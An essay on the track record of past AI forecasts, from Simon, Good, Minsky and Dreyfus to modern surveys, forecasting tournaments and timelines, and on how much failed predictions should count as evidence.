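I. J. Good's intelligence explosion is one of many predictions about AI whose dates have passed. The record of these predictions helps us judge how far to trust people who confidently expect a shortcut today, and those who confidently rule one out. Scoring the predictions fairly requires their original wording, because people often make early forecasts sound bolder when they repeat them.

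### Simon, Good and Minsky

In a November 1957 talk written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years. Dreyfus reprinted them in 1965, with two years left.

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | In 1996 a program by William McCune proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, but a person had proposed it |
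| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | In the 1990s some audiences took imitations of Bach by David Cope's program for the real thing, though critics disagreed about their value |
| Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs or statements about them | Psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing, but most of their theories still do not take this form |

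None of the four predictions came true by 1967. The chess prediction took forty years to come true instead of ten, and the theorem prediction took about as long, even on a generous reading. Simon and his colleagues had written in 1958 that existing programs needed only "moderate extrapolation" to fulfill the predictions. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Machines were still not proving such theorems by 1963.

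In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon said that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, points out that the sentence comes from a discussion of comparative advantage. Simon expected people to keep jobs that involve rough surroundings, some unstructured problems or face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser finds it unclear that he meant human-level AI. Even so, Simon claimed that machines would be technically capable of all the work by 1980, and he was wrong. His guess about which jobs would stay human longest has been much more accurate, since robots still struggle in unfamiliar kitchens.

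Good included margins of error in his forecasts. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he estimated the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. All his dates have passed, including 1978 and about 1994, which he gave in later forecasts. But the 1959 guess applied only if somebody built such a machine within 100 years, which Good considered more likely than not. That prediction runs until 2059 and looks far more reasonable than his dates.

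Marvin Minsky's authentic forecasts are less specific. In 1961, aged 33, he said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He died in 2016, before that happened, but the word "may" makes it hard to count the forecast as wrong. In 1967 he was convinced that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved. If a generation is 30 years, that forecast failed, because in 1997 the best machines could win at chess but could not reliably identify what was in a photograph.

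### The Life quotation

Critics often cite a much bolder forecast that Minsky probably never made. In November 1970, Brad Darrach quoted him in Life magazine as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and a few months later it would reach genius level. Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal. In a book published in 1997, he still called the quotation "made up".

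Muehlhauser found several reasons to believe Minsky. Darrach's article was about Shakey, a robot built in California. Bert Raphael, one of its builders, said that Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. Darrach wrote that such a robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth, but Shakey could barely travel along a straight corridor. He also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

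Minsky later recalled agreeing with John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", that an intelligent system might take between four and 400 years to build. The earliest source Muehlhauser found for this dates from 1981, so the recollection is weak evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970. A range that wide can hardly turn out wrong, but it is of little use for planning.

### What other researchers expected

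Most researchers of the period were less optimistic than Simon, Good and Minsky. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers with the intelligence of an adult human within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. No system met that description by 2022, so the largest and most pessimistic group was right. If the answers in the middle group were evenly spread, the median was about 42 years, or 2014. Michie does not seem to have asked respondents how confident they were.

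Some scientists challenged the optimists in person. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, who later chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, that Pierce's picture of computers was almost completely false. Pierce replied that he was "not at all converted". Minsky then offered to bet that an IBM 704, a computer of the 1950s, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to see it. By the time he died in 2002, banks were using computers to read handwritten cheques, though those computers were vastly faster than a 704.

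Claude Shannon's record as a forecaster depends on which of his statements one counts. Mitchell quotes a 1961 recording in which he confidently but wrongly expects something not too far from the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. He made a good forecast in a 1963 article, where he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came at all. Muehlhauser counts him among the sceptics.

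Famous forecasts are a poor sample of what the field believed. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications did not mention when human-level AI might arrive, and that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it. Later critics also had good reason to pick the worst forecasts.

### Collections of predictions

One way to reduce this bias is to collect as many predictions as possible. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of published statements and analysed the 95 that gave a date for AI. They reduced each prediction to a single year to compare how far away people expected AI to be. Experts and non-experts alike most often said 15 to 25 years. The experts contradicted one another considerably, and Armstrong and Sotala concluded that their predictions were indistinguishable from those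 of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet that the two researchers had constructed and interpreted wrongly, and they agreed with her. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, the main clue to the error was that the public data did not divide people into experts and non-experts. The correction removes a popular piece of evidence that experts have no special knowledge, but it doesn't show that they predict well.

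The sample has problems too. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection, which had 65 individual forecasts. He counted 5 by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. These three groups make up about 70% of the collection. But he also lists 29 forecasts as "other", which brings the total to 75 rather than 65 and lowers the share to 61%, which is still high.

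Contractors for a small research institute in California had assembled the collection, and one of the institute's founders belonged to the futurist group. People from another social circle might have found different forecasts. The cluster at 15 to 25 years may therefore partly reflect one community's views, though that range also suits anyone who wants a date near enough to matter but too distant to be proved wrong soon.

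*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five cases in detail. It concluded that experts were generally overconfident, that explicit models did better than expert judgement, and that every kind of prediction needed wider margins of uncertainty. One case was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had published a long list of predictions for 2009. Volunteers recruited by Armstrong rated a little over 40% of them as true or weakly true, while Kurzweil scored himself at 86%.

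### Dreyfus's boundary

Hubert Dreyfus correctly predicted that AI would not meet Simon's deadlines. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. But Dreyfus's claims about the limits of computers were much less accurate.

Hubert Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought digital computers could handle simple associations, such as looking up words in a dictionary, and simple formal problems, such as draughts. They could make only a little progress on complex formal problems, such as chess and Go, and none on informal activities, such as understanding ordinary language or recognising varied and distorted patterns. Significant progress in these last two areas would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort". He wrote in 1965 that the difficulties of the time suggested that "the boundary is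 near".

In the same paper Dreyfus wrote that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT beat Dreyfus soundly. Papert (1968) recalls in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* that he arranged the game. Dreyfus objected that he had only stated a fact about 1965, not made a prediction.

Papert asked whether Greenblatt's chess program was a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, because it was not the world champion, he was claiming only that machines were not superhuman, which hardly justified calling researchers deluded. If he said yes, his method of finding the limits of what machines could do had just failed, and nobody could tell where else it would fail.

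Papert also complained that Dreyfus, who treated the difference between chess and draughts as one of kind, ignored quantities. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, and a typical draughts position has about 7. Looking six moves ahead means considering about 730 million sequences in chess and about 118,000 in draughts. Chess is about 6,000 times harder by this measure, but more computing power and better ways of skipping bad moves can overcome such a difference.

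Read literally, Dreyfus's claims about digital computers were wrong, because Deep Blue, AlphaZero and today's language models all run on digital computers. Muehlhauser takes him to mean digital computers programmed with the methods of his day, and on that reading he was mostly right. Dreyfus quoted Shannon's suggestion of a machine whose parts work in groups instead of each having a simple function, which describes a neural network well. He did not foresee that ordinary computers could simulate one well enough.

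Dreyfus also correctly predicted that a chess player who could ask a machine to work out the details would be a formidable opponent. For some years after Deep Blue, such teams beat both people and programs. Papert's optimism was no more reliable than Simon's. In 1966 he planned for a group of students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, but computers still found it very difficult to recognise ordinary objects in photographs more than forty years later.

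### Hanson, LeCun and Mitchell

Robin Hanson based his estimate of a century or more partly on asking AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. In 2012 he reported that they typically answered 5% to 10%. At a constant rate, covering the full distance would take 200 to 400 years. This extrapolation is sensible if progress is steady, but it fails if a later technique can improve many subfields at once, as language models have done.

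Nobody can score Hanson's date until 2119, but some of his reasons for it are easier to judge. He told AI Impacts in 2019 that the current boom looked much like earlier ones, when demonstrations also impressed people. He said he would be very surprised to meet anyone with broad experience of AI who thought the field was almost there. Four years later Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, cut his own estimate from 30–50 years to 5–20, though without much confidence. The current boom has also produced a general-purpose program that hundreds of millions of people use, which no earlier boom did. These developments count against Hanson's reasons and should lower confidence in his estimate, although it has not failed.

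Yann LeCun made a claim that was much easier to test. In a podcast interview in January 2022, he described putting an object on a table and pushing the table. The object moves with the table, but he believed that no text in the world explained this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, language models were answering the question correctly. LeCun could reply that one right answer does not show an understanding of physics, and the gap between what language models and robots can do gives that reply some force, but he had chosen the example himself and had ruled out models ever learning it from text.

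In 2021 Mitchell avoided this mistake by writing mostly about the present. She described the skills needed for charades as far beyond anything AI could do at the time. She was right, but like Dreyfus in his remark about chess, she did not say how long this would stay true. She also cited Shane Legg's 2008 forecast that human-level AI would come in the mid-2020s as an example of optimism. Legg may have been somewhat early, depending on the definition, but he described the systems of 2026 far more accurately than most of his critics did.

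### Forecasting panels

Predictions about benchmarks can be scored sooner and more fairly, because forecasters have to commit to numbers. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI systems' best scores a year ahead. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they predicted about 13% by June 2022, but the best score was 50%. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, they predicted 57%, and the best model scored about 68%. But they overestimated progress in making image recognition resistant to deliberate interference.

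In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament, with similar results. It included AI specialists and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute concluded that the median expert on its newer panel was also substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

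People who are generally good at forecasting evidently had no advantage in predicting AI progress. They tend to start from how fast things usually change, which works well for elections and wars but failed for a technology that was speeding up. However, their errors were about benchmarks, and a model can reach a gold-medal standard in mathematics without being able to run a small office. The panels' longer-term forecasts about AGI could therefore still turn out right.

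### Surveys and current timelines

Since 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues have regularly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and separately when machines could fully automate every occupation. The table gives the year by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%:

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
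|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Researchers' predicted dates for when AI could do every task and every occupation should be close together, since occupations consist of tasks, but they are about 70 to 100 years apart. Hanson cited this inconsistency as a reason to distrust the 50-year estimates that researchers often give. He thought people answer abstract questions about the distant future with simple theories and too much confidence. The predicted date for every task also moved 13 years closer between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Researchers were right to respond to new evidence, but such a large shift suggests their earlier estimates had little basis.

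A March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is more directly relevant to shortcuts. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. They may not all expect a long route, since someone who thinks AGI needs just one more great idea would give the same answer. It will also be hard to judge whether they were right, because developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and better memory to language models, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that is still scaling or something new.

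The latest forecasts differ by decades, partly because they use different definitions. In July 2026 the median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was August 2028 for a "weakly general" system, which mainly has to pass a short list of tests, and October 2032 for a general one, which also has to assemble a model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Jack Clark of Anthropic told interviewers in May that there was roughly a 60% chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

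### Early success as evidence

The best-known explanation for failed optimism is the first-step fallacy. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel observed it in machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and thought a working system was close, with only a few problems left. But they had solved the simplest problems first, and the rest were very hard. This explains Léon Dostert's belief in 1954 that useful translation was three to five years away.

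The explanation does not account for Good's forecasts, because he had no early success to extrapolate from. He reasoned instead from the evolution of the brain and a guess about cost. The explanation is also little help in predicting which early successes will lead to further progress. Rosenblatt's perceptron, for example, did turn out to be an early step towards today's neural networks.

Sustained progress on new kinds of task is much stronger evidence that an approach will lead to AGI than an impressive demonstration is. SHRDLU never worked beyond its tabletop, while language models have improved in law, mathematics and programming together. To see how much the evidence can differ, suppose that one approach in ten leads to AGI, and that all of those approaches produce an impressive first program, but so do 80% of the dead ends. A first success then raises the chance that an approach leads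 to AGI only from 10% to about 12%. Suppose instead that all the approaches that lead to AGI keep improving for years across many unrelated fields, but only 10% of dead ends do. Seeing that improvement would raise the chance to about 53%. Nobody knows the real percentages.

The first of Mitchell's four fallacies, which includes the first-step fallacy, is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. That belief helps explain a mistake by Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Programs did become good at finding particular abnormalities in scans, but hospitals still employ radiologists, who also decide which scans to take, compare them with a patient's history and advise other doctors.

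### Easy tasks, hard tasks and bodies

The second fallacy she describes is assuming that what people find easy is easy for machines, which Moravec's paradox contradicts. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, thought the brain's systems for seeing and moving contain a billion years of experience, and that deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top of them. People don't notice how much work seeing takes, which would explain why Papert thought students could build so much of a vision system in a summer.

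But the paradox does not explain why Simon was wrong about theorems. People find mathematics very hard, so by Moravec's reasoning computers should have been good at it early, yet they took almost forty years to produce an important proof. Recognising faces and speech, which people do without effort, became routine for machines before research mathematics did. Some of the paradox's appeal may also come from people forgetting the cases that don't fit it. For example, adding a few small numbers is easy for both people and machines, and in 1970 writing a good novel was hard for people and impossible for machines.

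The fourth fallacy Mitchell describes is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain. It might explain the failure of Moravec's 1999 forecast that general-purpose robots with roughly a lizard's intelligence would exist by about 2010. Computers became fast enough, but the robots did not appear. A lack of good learning methods is an equally plausible cause, however, and the fallacy does not fit the history of language models. Mitchell criticises Hinton for predicting that machines would understand documents at a human level once networks grew from billions of connections to trillions. Networks without bodies have since become very good at working with documents, largely because developers made them bigger.

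### Misleading names

In 1976 Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, complained that his colleagues fooled themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. He called these names wishful mnemonics. If someone calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND, readers and even the programmer may assume that it understands something. McDermott proposed renaming it G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed it implemented understanding. He thought the General Problem Solver's name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

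IBM's Watson, which won the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011, is a good modern example. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on a project to have Watson advise doctors, then shelved it without using it on patients. Doctors reading a medical paper also judge whether it applies to a particular patient, and Watson's builders had not achieved that.

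Misleading names can't explain Simon's chess prediction, because the word "chess" was unambiguous and everyone agreed on what counted as winning. Dismissive names can also mislead. Someone who calls a language model "autocomplete" may conclude, without testing it, that it cannot solve a new problem. McDermott's remedy works equally well against that mistake.

### Money and publicity

Researchers who promise more may get more funding, and journalists prefer exciting stories. Patrick Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory, told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was hard to get, researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". The hope of money and attention may help explain the Navy's claims about the perceptron, and it probably contributed to Elon Musk's promise in 2019 that Tesla would have over a million fully self-driving cars on the road within a year.

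Claims can also grow as people repeat them, even when no money is at stake. Dreyfus wrote that Newell, Shaw and Simon described their unfinished chess program in 1958 as good in the opening. A year later the mathematician Norbert Wiener told a meeting of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. Another speaker said the machines already played a good game.

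Incentives do not explain Good's prediction, since he was a mathematician with no AI project to fund. Nor do they explain why AI researchers used a public panel in 1984 to warn against inflated expectations while funding was growing rapidly. Incentives can also influence critics. Papert complains that the New Yorker and other popular magazines gleefully repeated Dreyfus's story of the ten-year-old who beat a chess program. People with a stake in a prediction can also be nearly right. In March 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He missed the deadline, but by May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software.

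### How much a poor record should count

Suppose a company claims that a single idea will produce AGI within five years. If n earlier claims of the same kind all failed, Laplace's rule of succession gives 1/(n + 2) as a rough starting estimate of the chance that this one will come true. After ten failures, the estimate is about 8%. But Simon, Newell and Minsky knew one another and relied on the same few programs, so their failures were not independent. If the ten claims are only as informative as three independent ones, the estimate rises to 20%.

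Evidence specific to the claim can easily outweigh this. Suppose the company shows a result that is ten times as likely if its idea works as if it doesn't. The 8% then rises to about 48%, and the 20% to about 71%. A controlled experiment that outsiders have repeated might be that strong. A demonstration that the company chose and ran itself is much weaker, because most failed projects had good demonstrations too.

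Failed dates are also weaker evidence than they seem. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so every earlier date has to be wrong even if the last one is right. A long series of missed deadlines is a good reason to distrust confident dates, but it is little evidence about whether AGI is possible or whether a particular method will lead to it. Dreyfus concluded from early failures that computers could not get past a certain boundary, but they later did.

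The same arithmetic applies to claims that machines will never do something. LeCun's claim about the table and Dreyfus's claim about chess programs both failed, and a new claim that language models cannot in principle do some task should also start with a low probability. Specific evidence can raise that probability, such as a proof, or a series of models that get much larger without improving at the task.

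Muehlhauser tried to imagine what he would have believed about AI in the 1960s. If he had read for fewer than 15 hours, guided mostly by optimists such as Simon and Minsky, he might well have shared their optimism. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously attempted an estimate, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to the views of Shannon and Pierce. He admits that he cannot set aside his knowledge of what happened later. The evidence that would have changed his mind was already available in the programs' results and in Dreyfus's report, and most of it concerned what the programs could not yet do.
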